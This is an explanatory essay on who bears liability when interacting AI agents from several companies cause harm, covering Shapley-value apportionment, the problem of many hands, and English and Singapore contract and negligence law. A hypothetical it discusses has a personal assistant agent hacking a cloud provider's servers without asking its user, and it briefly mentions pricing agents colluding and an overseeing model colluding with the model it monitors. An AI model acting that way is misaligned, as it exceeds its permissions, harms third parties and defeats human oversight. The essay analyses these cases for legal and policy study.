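# Regulating failures of interacting AI systems: unclear responsibility and the incentive to research them

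## What multi-agent failures are, and the argument about research incentives

Companies now use AI agents for jobs such as ordering stock, answering customers and writing software, and these agents have begun to interact with agents that other companies run. When these interactions go wrong, it can be hard to say which company should be held responsible for the damage. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) argued in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that this uncertainty may make such failures hard to regulate, and so give AI companies less reason to study them.

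Suppose a hospital group orders its drugs through an AI agent made by one company. Its wholesaler uses a second company's agent to ration and price stock, and a third company's agent watches wholesale prices and sends out shortage alerts. One week the purchasing agent orders a little extra of an antibiotic, as a careful pharmacist might. The wholesaler's agent treats the larger order as rising demand and raises the price. The increase triggers a shortage alert, and the purchasing agent responds by ordering more. After a few rounds, the hospital group holds half a year's supply, and a small clinic across town that uses no agents has none. Each agent did roughly what its maker advertised, but the clinic would have had its antibiotic if any one of the three had been absent.

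### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, with limited human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the usual design as a repeating cycle in which a large language model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the antibiotic case, the wholesaler is a deployer, and the firm that sold it the pricing agent is a developer. An orchestrating agent divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. Some commercial coding tools do this when they start several worker agents on parts of one job.

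A multi-agent failure is a harm that arises from the interaction of two or more AI agents and that no fault in one of them can fully explain. Many such harms still begin with an ordinary mistake by one agent. Reid and colleagues cite work by Barrak on a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic). A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. The planner is at fault for the bad plan, but the chain as a whole let it pass through the executor and the critic. Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages, for example by writing to the same calendar or codebase.

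An experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) suggests how working in a group can itself lower safety. On a task concerning sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, safety was scored by sensitivity, the share of true cases caught, and teams of agents scored lower than single agents. Whether a run tested its work, discovered the problem and fixed it accounted for most of the gap. Making one agent the safety lead raised the team's score by about 26 percentage points, and those three behaviours accounted for roughly three-quarters of that gain. Giving the team a safety document raised the score by about 15 points, but the behaviours accounted for hardly any of that gain. The pattern fits diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a duty to the others. The experimenters could appoint a safety lead because they controlled the whole team, but three separate companies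 have nobody to appoint one.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by what people wanted from the system.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a plain sentence that leaves out the departure airport and the fare class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with blank fields would have made it stop and ask for the missing details. Cemri and colleagues traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between the agents.

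Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Suppose two delivery firms' routing agents both send vans down the same side street to save four minutes, and the street jams. Each agent did what its owner wanted. Hammond and colleagues therefore argue that aligning every agent with its owner will not prevent conflict where the owners' interests diverge.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers in a market. Delaney and colleagues point to apparent collusion between fairly simple algorithms that set fuel prices. They also note that some AI safety plans use one model to oversee another, and that collusion between the two would undermine those plans.

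This scheme classifies failures by the agents' goals, so it handles accidents a little awkwardly. The antibiotic shortage counts as conflict because a hospital group and a wholesaler want different things, even though nobody was fighting. In a similar case, the "flash crash" of 2010, hard-to-predict interactions between trading algorithms helped to briefly erase roughly a trillion dollars of stock market value. Delaney and colleagues classify the crash separately, as emergent behaviour. Hammond and colleagues treat feedback loops as a risk factor that can produce failures largely regardless of the agents' incentives.

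### Who governs the agents

How hard it is to determine who is responsible depends heavily on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum level of governance that any two agents in an interaction share.

In a singular setting, one organisation governs every agent. An insurer that runs its own claims pipeline, for example, can set each agent's permissions, read all the logs and shut the pipeline down. It is also the obvious party to hold responsible for the result, whichever agent made the mistake. If an outside vendor supplied the agent, the developer and deployer can still dispute who should pay, but the person harmed at least knows whom to make a claim against.

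In a federated setting, several organisations share agreed rules, but each controls only its own agents. An example is a group of companies whose agents trade on one marketplace. The agreement they sign to take part can settle in advance what records everyone keeps and who pays for what, if it includes those terms.

In an open setting, no common authority oversees the agents. They meet over public infrastructure and treat each other as untrusted by default, and any rules are ones the participants have adopted voluntarily. A company may not know who owns the agent that its own agent is dealing with.

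Reid and colleagues warn that a business can enter the open setting without noticing. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers, only one agent is involved until a customer sends their own. In consultations with industry, they found that, as of mid-2026, companies rarely connected agents to one another by design, and public-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict guardrails. But consumers' own agents were starting to use those services. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* had described most multi-agent dynamics as still in the future; eighteen months later, cross-company cases were beginning to appear in ordinary business use.

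### Three ways to make a company bear the cost

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. The clinic sues, and a court decides which companies pay. A preventive rule applies before any harm, as when a regulator might require every purchasing agent to pass a test or every deployer to keep logs. A damaged reputation can hurt a firm without any state action. Hospitals hear about the shortage and stop buying from the firm they blame, and good engineers go to work somewhere else.

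Uncertainty about who caused a harm weakens liability and customer pressure more than it weakens direct rules. A court needs some view of who contributed before it can order anyone to pay, and customers cannot punish a firm they cannot identify. But a duty to keep logs applies to every deployer, and a regulator can enforce it without knowing who caused a particular harm. Delaney and colleagues discuss liability under the heading of regulation. They suggest, for example, that the prospect of liability for serious accidents could restrain companies from letting their systems seek power in dangerous ways. "Regulation" in their argument therefore has to cover both liability and direct rules.

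### The argument in steps

Delaney and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of safety research AI companies were likely to neglect, so that governments and philanthropists could allocate their own money sensibly. They sorted the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic and found none that belonged chiefly under multi-agent safety. Since companies do not publish everything, they also asked what a company stood to gain from each topic, in reputation, in readiness for regulation and in the usefulness of its products. Their case about regulation takes up a single sentence, plus an assumption from their methods section. In steps, it runs:

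1. When AI agents from different companies interact and cause harm, it is often unclear who is responsible.
2. Unclear responsibility makes it hard to construct effective regulation for such failures.
3. Companies do safety research partly in order to comply with regulation.
4. So companies have a weaker incentive to research multi-agent failures than they would have if responsibility were clear.

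The word "may" explicitly qualifies the second step of the argument, that unclear responsibility "may make it especially difficult to construct effective regulations". The sentence assumes that responsibility is unclear. The neighbouring passage on reputation makes the more careful claim that it might not be obvious whom to blame.

That passage similarly argues that when a single system fails, people can trace the failure to its developer and hold the developer to account. When the failure emerges from several systems, accountability is harder, and no single firm has to bear all the reputational damage. A footnote adds obstacles unrelated to blame. Testing how two companies' agents behave together may require the companies to cooperate, which takes time, puts trade secrets at risk and might raise antitrust concerns. According to the footnote, these obstacles do not rule cooperation out, since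 the law already lets competitors work together on standards and several leading AI companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for cooperation on safety.

As companies deploy more agents, agents that interact and cooperate well become more valuable. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect the research to become more relevant to AI companies, even if unclear attribution remains a barrier. The strength of this commercial incentive depends on the type of failure and whom it harms. A booking agent that sends people to the wrong airport loses customers, so its developer has a strong reason to work on miscoordination. Vans that jam a side street mostly annoy people who are not customers, so the incentive to prevent this is weaker. Pricing agents that collude make money for the firms that deploy them, so the incentive can favor the failure.

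Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had made a related argument four years earlier, about human extinction rather than everyday harm. In one of their scenarios, a group runs a powerful AI system, a second group releases an algorithm that the system picks up, and the combination is dangerous although neither group alone is responsible for it. Each group has local reasons to continue anyway. In an interview that same year, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said that companies will learn to make a system do what its user wants, because that sells, but will neglect problems that are both hard and unprofitable to solve, such as coordination failures between several companies that are "nobody's fault".

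Critch's version of the argument is based on externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction, and it would hold even if regulation were easy to write. He thought a country could simply require rival companies' self-driving cars to cooperate with each other. He saw the serious difficulty as regulating between countries, where there is no central regulator.

### What would have to be true

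Responsibility would have to be unclear often enough to matter, which excludes most one-off settings. The kind of unclarity also matters. Sometimes nobody can reconstruct what the agents did, and better logs would help a court. At other times everyone knows what happened but not who should pay. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) takes an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which two factories each decide whether to pollute a river and the fish die only if both do. If both pollute, the facts are clear and both factories are responsible, so a court would need a rule for dividing the damages between them rather than better logs.

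Unclear responsibility makes regulation hard only if the regulation depends on knowing who is responsible. Liability does, although courts have long experience with harms caused by several parties. Preventive rules must be hard for some other reason, plausibly that regulators do not know what to require. Developers test AI systems in isolation, as Hammond and colleagues complain. If Reid and colleagues are right that multi-agent failures do not break down into failures of individual agents, good test results for each agent are little evidence that the group is safe. But this lack of knowledge is a different problem from unclear responsibility, and it makes the argument somewhat circular, since weak regulation becomes both a cause and a result of weak research.

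Regulation would also have to increase research budgets. Delaney and colleagues think legal requirements for safety evaluations give companies a reason to develop such tests. But they suspect regulation discourages companies from deliberately building misaligned models to study them, since the findings could invite new rules and a company that demonstrably knew of a danger is more likely to look negligent in court. Regulation could either encourage or discourage research on interacting agents. For example, if a developer showed that its own agent slides into price-fixing, a plaintiff could use that result against it.

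Even if all of that is granted, it follows only that companies have a weaker incentive to do this research than they otherwise would. They may still spend heavily on it, because customers want agents that work well together. The claim that too little research gets done also requires that commercial demand leaves a gap and that universities, governments and charities do not fill it. If there is such a gap, it is most likely in research on conflict and collusion in open settings, where the injured party is not a customer of any company involved and has no agreement with any of them.

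## How responsibility becomes unclear when AI systems interact

Delaney and colleagues' first premise is that responsibility is often unclear, which can happen for very different reasons. Sometimes the facts are missing. But investigators may also know exactly what happened, and responsibility can still be unclear because almost no one counts as a cause under the usual test of causation, because no company was careless, or because several were and a court has no basis for dividing the damages among them.

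### A $9 million loss on cocoa

A chocolate maker buys cocoa through a purchasing agent that company X built. One evening a seller offers 6,000 tonnes at $7,500 a tonne. X's agent checks the going price with a search agent from company Y, which returns the latest figure in a weekly trade index, also $7,500. But that figure is six days old, and the market price has since fallen to $6,000 on news of a good harvest. X's agent is instructed to accept any offer within 2% of the going price, so it places the order. A payment agent from company Z checks that the invoice matches the order and pays. The chocolate maker could have cancelled at any point before the money left, but the whole sequence takes four minutes. The chocolate maker has paid $45 million for cocoa worth $36 million.

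All three agents worked as specified. Y had to supply the latest index figure, and Z had to pay invoices that matched orders. The legal writer Anita Srinivasan describes a similar chain on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, in which one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's agent. No human chose that combination of agents, and the customer at the top of the chain may not know that the other two companies were involved.

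Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) put questions like this to a working group of more than twenty members of the country's legal community, including some from Google, Meta and OpenAI. IMDA's resulting paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), describes a problem of principle, which is that it may be unclear who is to blame, or in what proportions, even when all the facts are known. It also describes a problem of evidence, since getting the facts may cost too much, take too long or be obstructed by trade secrets.

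### Working out what happened

Readers of the cocoa story know all the facts, but the chocolate maker's only evidence is an invoice that does not match the market price. Any logs that exist belong to three companies, and the chocolate maker has a contract with only one of them. Srinivasan writes that handoffs between agents are typically not logged and are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

Members of the Singapore group disagreed about how serious this problem of proof is. Some thought courts would adapt, as they had to difficult proof before, while others thought AI was far worse than anything courts were used to. Given enough time and access, an expert can read ordinary code and look for errors. With a trained model, the expert would also have to ask whether the training data were large and varied enough, and there is no standard for judging that. An agent's written reasoning is only partly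 useful as evidence because it does not always match what produced the action.

Even with complete records, it is often hard to tell which component caused a failure and when. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Experts labelled the component responsible for each failure and the step at which the run went wrong. The researchers tested automated investigators against those labels. With full records of instructions, inputs, outputs and tool use, their standard investigator named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. With little more than the outputs, it did so in about 54% and 17%. X's engineers would have roughly this limited view of Y's agent, because they can see that it returned $7,500 but not the instructions that led it to use a weekly index. The language models in these tests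 date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

A later method's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of failure. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to pick out the step where a run went wrong. It found the exact step in 90.9% of runs into which researchers had planted an error, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, which are the kind people will sue over. The program had 6,257 planted failures to learn from and only 218 natural ones, so some of the gap may come from a shortage of natural examples.

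Chen and colleagues' experts did not fully agree either. Their first independent labels scored 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers needed a rule about blame to define a right answer. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to check facts misses it, they blame the checker. Under that rule, Z is not to blame for the cocoa, because nobody gave its agent the job of checking prices. Y could reply that somebody should have. More log files will not settle that dispute, because it is about principle.

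### Would it have happened anyway?

Under the usual first test of causation, a party is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without that party's conduct. In the cocoa case, all three companies are causes. Without Y's figure, X's agent would have had no reason to accept the offer. Without X's order, there would have been nothing to pay for. Without Z's agent, the invoice would have waited for a clerk, who would have seen the morning price and cancelled.

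The test cannot rank them. It shows only that someone was one causal factor among many, as the political theorist Dennis Thompson explains in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). To call one of them *the* cause, people have to rely on what they expected each party to do. Computer scientists face the same problem when they try to define the faulty step in a failed run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that one run may contain several steps, by different agents, where a correction would have fixed the result.

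Now suppose that Z's agent also offers a price check, based on what Z's other customers paid for cocoa last week, and that X's agent accepts an offer if either Y's figure or Z's supports it. Both figures are $7,500. Suppose also that the chocolate maker's bank would have sent the money just as fast without Z. If either Y or Z had not been involved, the purchase would still have gone ahead on the other's figure, so neither company is a but-for cause. That leaves only X, whose agent was the one that supplied no stale price.

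The reasoning that clears Y and Z is respectable, though many people will feel that the result is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* holds that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided by acting differently, and neither Y nor Z could have avoided this one alone. Thompson treats the argument as a familiar bad excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it excuses Y, it equally excuses Z, so neither company would be responsible even though each supplied a bad price.

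Thompson adopts a revised test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which conduct counts as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient cause. Y's figure would have been necessary without Z's, and Z's without Y's, so both companies count as causes. Cases involving AI agents may often require this test, since two agents that draw on the same data or run on the same underlying model will tend to be wrong at the same time. But the test establishes only whether each company was a cause, and the chocolate maker also wants to know how much each one owes.

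### Splitting the loss

The best-known formula for dividing a joint result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Imagine the companies joining one at a time. Each company is liable for whatever extra loss appears at the moment it joins. Since the result depends on the order, the formula takes the average over all possible orders:

share of company *i* = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all orders, of [*L*(*P* and *i*) − *L*(*P*)]

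Here *n* is the number of companies, *P* is the group that has already joined when *i* arrives, and *L* is the loss that a given group produces.

Three companies can join in six orders. In the original cocoa case, it takes all three to cause the loss, so the loss occurs only when the last one joins. Each company comes last in two of the six orders, so each owes a third of the loss, or $3 million.

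With two stale prices, X owes $6 million, because its arrival triggers the loss whenever Y or Z is already there, which happens in four of the six orders. Y triggers the loss only in the order X, Y, Z, and Z only in the order X, Z, Y, so they owe $1.5 million each. That is half of what they would have owed before, because each now shares its mistake with the other. With ten suppliers of the same stale price, each supplier would owe about $82,000 and X would owe more than $8 million. That may be fair to X, which built an agent that trusts any one source, but it also means that a supplier owes little for a wrong price that everyone else is supplying too.

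Researchers like the Shapley value because it meets some reasonable conditions. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which applies it to teams of language models, lists three: equal contributors get equal shares, an agent with no effect gets nothing, and the shares add up to the total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to divide responsibility among agents. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) starts from a different problem, losses that spread through a network. Its method gives more weight to parties that sit on many of the paths along which a loss could have been stopped, especially short paths, and the resulting weights are Shapley values.

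The formula does not define "without Z". The calculation above compares Z's agent with no agent at all. A lawyer for Z would rather compare it with ordinary payment software, which also pays any invoice that matches an order, and by that comparison Z made no difference. The other two parties' shares also depend on what a careful agent would have done in place of theirs.

| What each agent is compared with | X | Y | Z |
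|---|---|---|---|
| No agent at all | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| A careful agent; a careful purchasing agent would have asked for a same-day price | $4.5m | $4.5m | $0 |
| A careful agent; a careful purchasing agent would have bought a third of the cocoa first | $3m | $6m | $0 |

In both lower rows, a careful search agent would have returned the day's price. In the bottom row, a careful X would still have lost $3 million on Y's stale figure, so Y bears more of the blame. The facts and the formula are the same in every row. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses Shapley values to trace extreme events to particular actions, sets its baseline by having experts choose a safe action to replace each real one. In the cocoa case, an expert's opinion of what a safe payment agent does could be worth $3 million to Z.

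A court might not want to use the Shapley value. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses a principle from the economics of law that puts liability on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. That could be Y alone, if adding a date to the price would have been enough. The Singapore group thought that control over the system was relevant, and perhaps also who profits from it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) scores each party on several dimensions of responsibility and combines the scores using weights. It recommends recording the weights explicitly, which seems wise because somebody has to choose them.

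When the difficulty is how to divide responsibility among the parties, a contract or statute could settle it, even with a rule as crude as equal shares. People could still dispute the division, but each party's share would be clear.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980, long before AI agents existed, Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each person by what they caused and what they could have done differently, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. In his later essay, he admitted that individual faults may not fully account for the harm. After an oil spill, investigators may find every individual who made a mistake, and the sum of their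 faults can still look small beside the damage. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that responsibility falls short in principle, and trace this conclusion mainly to those philosophers' methods.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument and extends it to machine learning. Many hands was one of four barriers to accountability she identified, and she had already noticed that software often depends on other software that may be unreliable. The other three are ways of avoiding responsibility for harm. People treat bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and sell software under terms that disclaim liability. Y can call the delay in its index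 a known limitation, X can say that the agent made the decision, and the terms of X, Y and Z may all leave the risk with the customer. Nissenbaum thought these barriers came from how companies make and sell software and were not inherent in software itself.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can be responsible only for what they control, and that no one controls some machines. In one of his examples, an elevator system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation, and the building's operator had not chosen those settings. Matthias concluded that holding either of them responsible would be unjust.

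Thompson, Nissenbaum and Matthias describe different problems. Thompson's officials are at least partly responsible, but it is hard to work out how responsibility divides among them. Nissenbaum's software companies could answer for the harm but have found ways to avoid it. In Matthias's cases, nobody ought to answer for the harm. The cocoa loss is a case of many hands that also involves Nissenbaum's barriers. It is not an example of Matthias's gap, because anyone at Y could have known that a weekly index is sometimes six days old.

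### Can companies plead that they could not have known?

Other losses are much more like Matthias's elevator. The Singapore group analysed a hypothetical case in which Alice tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs one of her documents, but the cloud company that stores it is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company's servers. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. Its written reasoning shows that it would have consulted her, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. The group thought that everyone involved, from the model's developer to Alice, might have taken reasonable care.

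One objection is that these companies chose to put unpredictable agents on the market. Some members of the group argued that since agents are known to do unexpected things, everyone who builds, deploys or uses one has foreseen that risk and accepted it. They added that companies choose how much freedom to give an agent, for instance when they give it a web browser. Thompson similarly argues that executives can be responsible for a blunder they didn't foresee if they should have known that blunders of that kind were likely. Even Matthias concedes, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such an elevator without proper warnings, though he adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

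The strength of this objection depends on how broadly one describes the harm. In Singapore, as in other common law countries, a defendant generally must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but not how it came about. If a trading agent steals from other users' accounts, its owner could hardly have foreseen the theft, but could have foreseen that the agent might lose people money, and that may be enough. Hacking by a personal assistant is harder to treat as a foreseeable type of harm. Members of the group said it was arguably out of all proportion to the agent's daily errands. And if it is enough to foresee that *something* unforeseen will happen, a company is liable for everything its agent does. Gabison and Xian point out that providers resist such open-ended liability because they cannot anticipate how customers will use their agents.

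Yao (2026) replies in *Acting with AI* that general foresight can show that a company owed people some duty of care, but not how to divide the fault between several parties. X, Y and Z all knew that agents sometimes misbehave when they interact with other agents, and the chocolate maker probably knew it too. If that foresight makes X, Y and Z responsible, it also makes the chocolate maker responsible, even though it was the victim.

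The objection is therefore a strong reply to the claim that nobody is responsible, and it shrinks Matthias's gap considerably, but it does not help with the problem of shares. The gap may also shrink over time. Cooper and colleagues observe that what people accept as an unavoidable bug changes as tools improve, and that an error once excused can later count as negligence. If somebody develops a good test for how purchasing agents behave with unfamiliar search agents, X will find it harder to say that it could not have known.

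### Nobody to name, or nobody who can pay

Sometimes the company responsible is hard to identify even when the rule for assigning responsibility is clear. Suppose everyone agrees that the supplier of a stale price should pay, and X's log shows that the price came from an agent called "price-finder-7". If nothing ties that name to a business, the chocolate maker does not know which company to contact. Srinivasan argues that even perfect logs cannot link a harmful act to the party behind it unless agents carry some verifiable identity.

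The responsible company may also be easy to find but unable to pay. If Y owes $3 million and has $200,000 in the bank, Y's responsibility is clear, and legal systems have rules for deciding whether the chocolate maker or X and Z absorb the other $2.8 million. For Delaney and colleagues' argument, though, the effect is similar to that of unclear responsibility, because a small developer with few assets has little to fear from a large claim, however plainly it is at fault.

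Companies can deliberately produce the same result through contracts. The Singapore group expected companies with more bargaining power to push risk onto those with less, leaving consumers with most of it. Alice's provider had warned her that the agent might do unexpected things and that she remained responsible for its actions. Such a disclaimer allocates responsibility clearly, but Alice may not have been able to do anything useful with it.

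### What changes with a single owner

Suppose X had built all three agents and ran them itself, as in Reid and colleagues' singular setting. X could not use a supplier's trade secrets as an excuse. The two stale prices would no longer make it unclear who caused the loss, because both came from X and the loss would not have happened without it. X might still want to know which of its agents to charge the $9 million to, but that would be an internal accounting matter. Company law works similarly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that it holds the firm liable as one legal entity, so courts need not divide liability among employees, and takes this as a sign that groups of agents could have something similar. For three separate companies, somebody would first have to create and fund such an entity.

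Even when one company owns all the interacting systems, it can be hard to find out what went wrong. Chen and colleagues' investigators had complete access to the systems they studied, yet they misidentified the step where the failure occurred about 70% of the time. The victim often does not need to know the step. But if the law requires proof of carelessness, the chocolate maker has to show that X did something a reasonable company would not have done, which is hard when X itself cannot tell what went wrong. Alice's case would not be much easier either if one company had made both the model and the assistant. That company might have tested both carefully, which would leave open whether the people whose files leaked should bear the loss.

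## What liability law can do when several companies' agents cause harm

The chocolate maker that overpaid $9 million for cocoa has to choose a specific company to sue and a legal ground for the claim, and each ground has its own conditions. According to Solicitors Journal, no court had decided a case directly about AI agents by August 2026, so lawyers are relying on older cases about people, products and simpler software.

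In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of how English law applies to these harms. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue the agent itself, but the statement concludes that existing law can deal with most AI harms without a special regime. The statement does not bind courts, but an English judge adopted the taskforce's 2019 analysis of cryptoassets within weeks of its publication.

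### Contract

The chocolate maker's best claim is against X, the one company it has a contract with. If X promised that its agent would buy only at current market prices, the chocolate maker only has to prove the promise, the breach and the loss. X is then liable even if it was careful and the bad figure came from Y. X can try to recover its loss from Y under any contract between them.

The UKJT expects that contract will generally be the main basis for allocating liability within an AI supply chain, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, citing the taskforce's earlier draft, says that how much of a loss can be passed up the chain depends on the warranties, indemnities and exclusions in each contract. If X's terms cap its liability at a year's fees of $50,000, the chocolate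 maker recovers $50,000 and bears the other $8.95 million. Courts can strike out some unfair exclusions, but do so less readily in contracts between businesses.

Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity. The chocolate maker cannot enforce a promise that Y made to X, and the clinic that ran out of antibiotics had no contract with any of the companies whose agents emptied the warehouse. The problem is worse when agents choose one another at run time. X's agent may have accepted, in passing, standard terms in which Y disclaims every risk, or X and Y may have no contract at all.

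A better contract with the cocoa seller could have avoided the dispute. IMDA's working group gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods all week while a human reviews the purchases only at the end of the week. The company could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within the week. With that right, the chocolate maker would have cancelled the next morning. But cocoa sellers would charge a lot for it, since buyers would cancel whenever the price fell during the week.

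### Undoing a bad trade: Quoine v B2C2

Without such a term, the chocolate maker might argue that the purchase was a mistake and should not stand. The leading case on mistakes between trading programs comes from Singapore.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In 2017 it failed to update some security credentials, which cut its pricing software off from outside market data. B2C2, whose own program traded on the exchange, sold Ether for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate as a result. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that lets a mistaken side escape a contract if the other side knew about the mistake when the contract was made.

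Two programs had made the contracts with no human involved at the time, so the Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. In 2020 the majority held that it was the programmer's knowledge when writing the program. B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have had to see it as a gross error. Trades at 250 times the market rate would easily meet that test.

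Neither test would help the chocolate maker, because a reasonable trader might well see paying 25% too much as just a poor deal. But the majority's test would be harder to apply to AI agents. Quoine concerned deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so it made some sense to ask what the programmer had in mind. An agent built on a language model can make choices that its programmer never considered, and IMDA's working group worried that a company could then escape responsibility by saying that its agent had behaved unexpectedly. The dissenter's test is easier to apply to agents because it depends on the trade and not on the program, but traders would have to guess what a judge will later find commercially reasonable.

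The judges in Quoine knew what both programs had done but still disagreed about whether the trades should stand, so better records would not have settled the disagreement.

### Negligence

The chocolate maker has no contract with Y or Z, so it would have to sue them for negligence. It must show that they owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the loss, and that the loss was not too remote.

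Duty is the biggest obstacle because the chocolate maker's loss is purely financial, with no injury or property damage. This obstacle has little to do with AI. English law imposes no duty to protect others from purely financial loss unless there is a "special relationship" in which one party took on responsibility to the other. Pinsent Masons report that the UKJT's draft noted that this will generally involve a contract. Y gave its figure to X's agent and may never have heard of the chocolate maker. American courts also generally reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. Singapore's courts use the same test of duty for physical and financial loss, but they still require a close enough relationship between the parties.

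IMDA's working group met the same obstacle in the case of Alice's hacking assistant. Even if the assistant's maker was best placed to prevent the hack, a duty to everyone whose files leaked might amount to a duty to the whole world. The counter-argument was that companies intend these products for use at scale, and people already expect companies to keep patching them. Agents that pick their own partners make this problem harder, because two companies' agents can do business even when the companies have no relationship that a court could point to. A duty would be much easier to establish if Y's agent had supplied a wrong drug dose and injured a patient.

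Breach looks more promising. Y could easily have dated the price, and X let its agent spend $45 million based on one unverified figure. Z is harder to fault. Proving breach is still difficult because courts usually judge reasonable care partly by what others in the trade do, and this trade is new. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security, though norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. Some members of the Singapore group would ask model developers to test only for general risks and leave specific risks to the companies that deploy the agents. Others thought developers had the most control and should do more. Dividing the work between developers and deployers can leave interactions untested. The group noted that a model's developer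 will not have tested how a finished system's memory, tools and outside connections behave together.

Causation is easy to prove in the original cocoa case and harder in the version with two stale prices. When two fires merge before burning down a house, American courts have long treated each fire as a cause.

The UKJT's final statement adds a related principle, material contribution to damage. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, it applies when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to the same harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The victim then only has to show that a party's breach materially contributed to the harm. Courts have mostly used it for industrial disease and medical negligence, but the taskforce sees no reason in principle not to use it for AI.

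*New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) retells the statement's example of two waste plants. It closely resembles Halpern's two polluting factories, except that both plants are negligent and an AI system runs one of them. With only two plants, the ordinary test may be enough, because if neither would have crossed the threshold alone, each was necessary. The principle matters more when there are many contributors. Suppose six hospitals' purchasing agents each over-order an antibiotic, and any five of the orders would have emptied the warehouse. No single order was necessary or sufficient. Failures of interacting agents could often look like this, but the principle helps only if each hospital was also careless.

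Remoteness is not an obstacle in the cocoa case, because a stale price predictably leads to overpayment. For less predictable behaviour, the UKJT, as quoted by Freshfields, thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It follows, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, that a developer's exposure grows as its system needs less human input. Companies that make general-purpose models are mostly less exposed, at least when others use those models in ways that are unforeseeable or badly tested.

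### Vicarious liability and agency

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. According to the UKJT, English law does not make a company liable for its AI agent in the same way, because vicarious liability passes one person's liability on to another, and an AI agent cannot be liable. A company can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses an AI agent carelessly.

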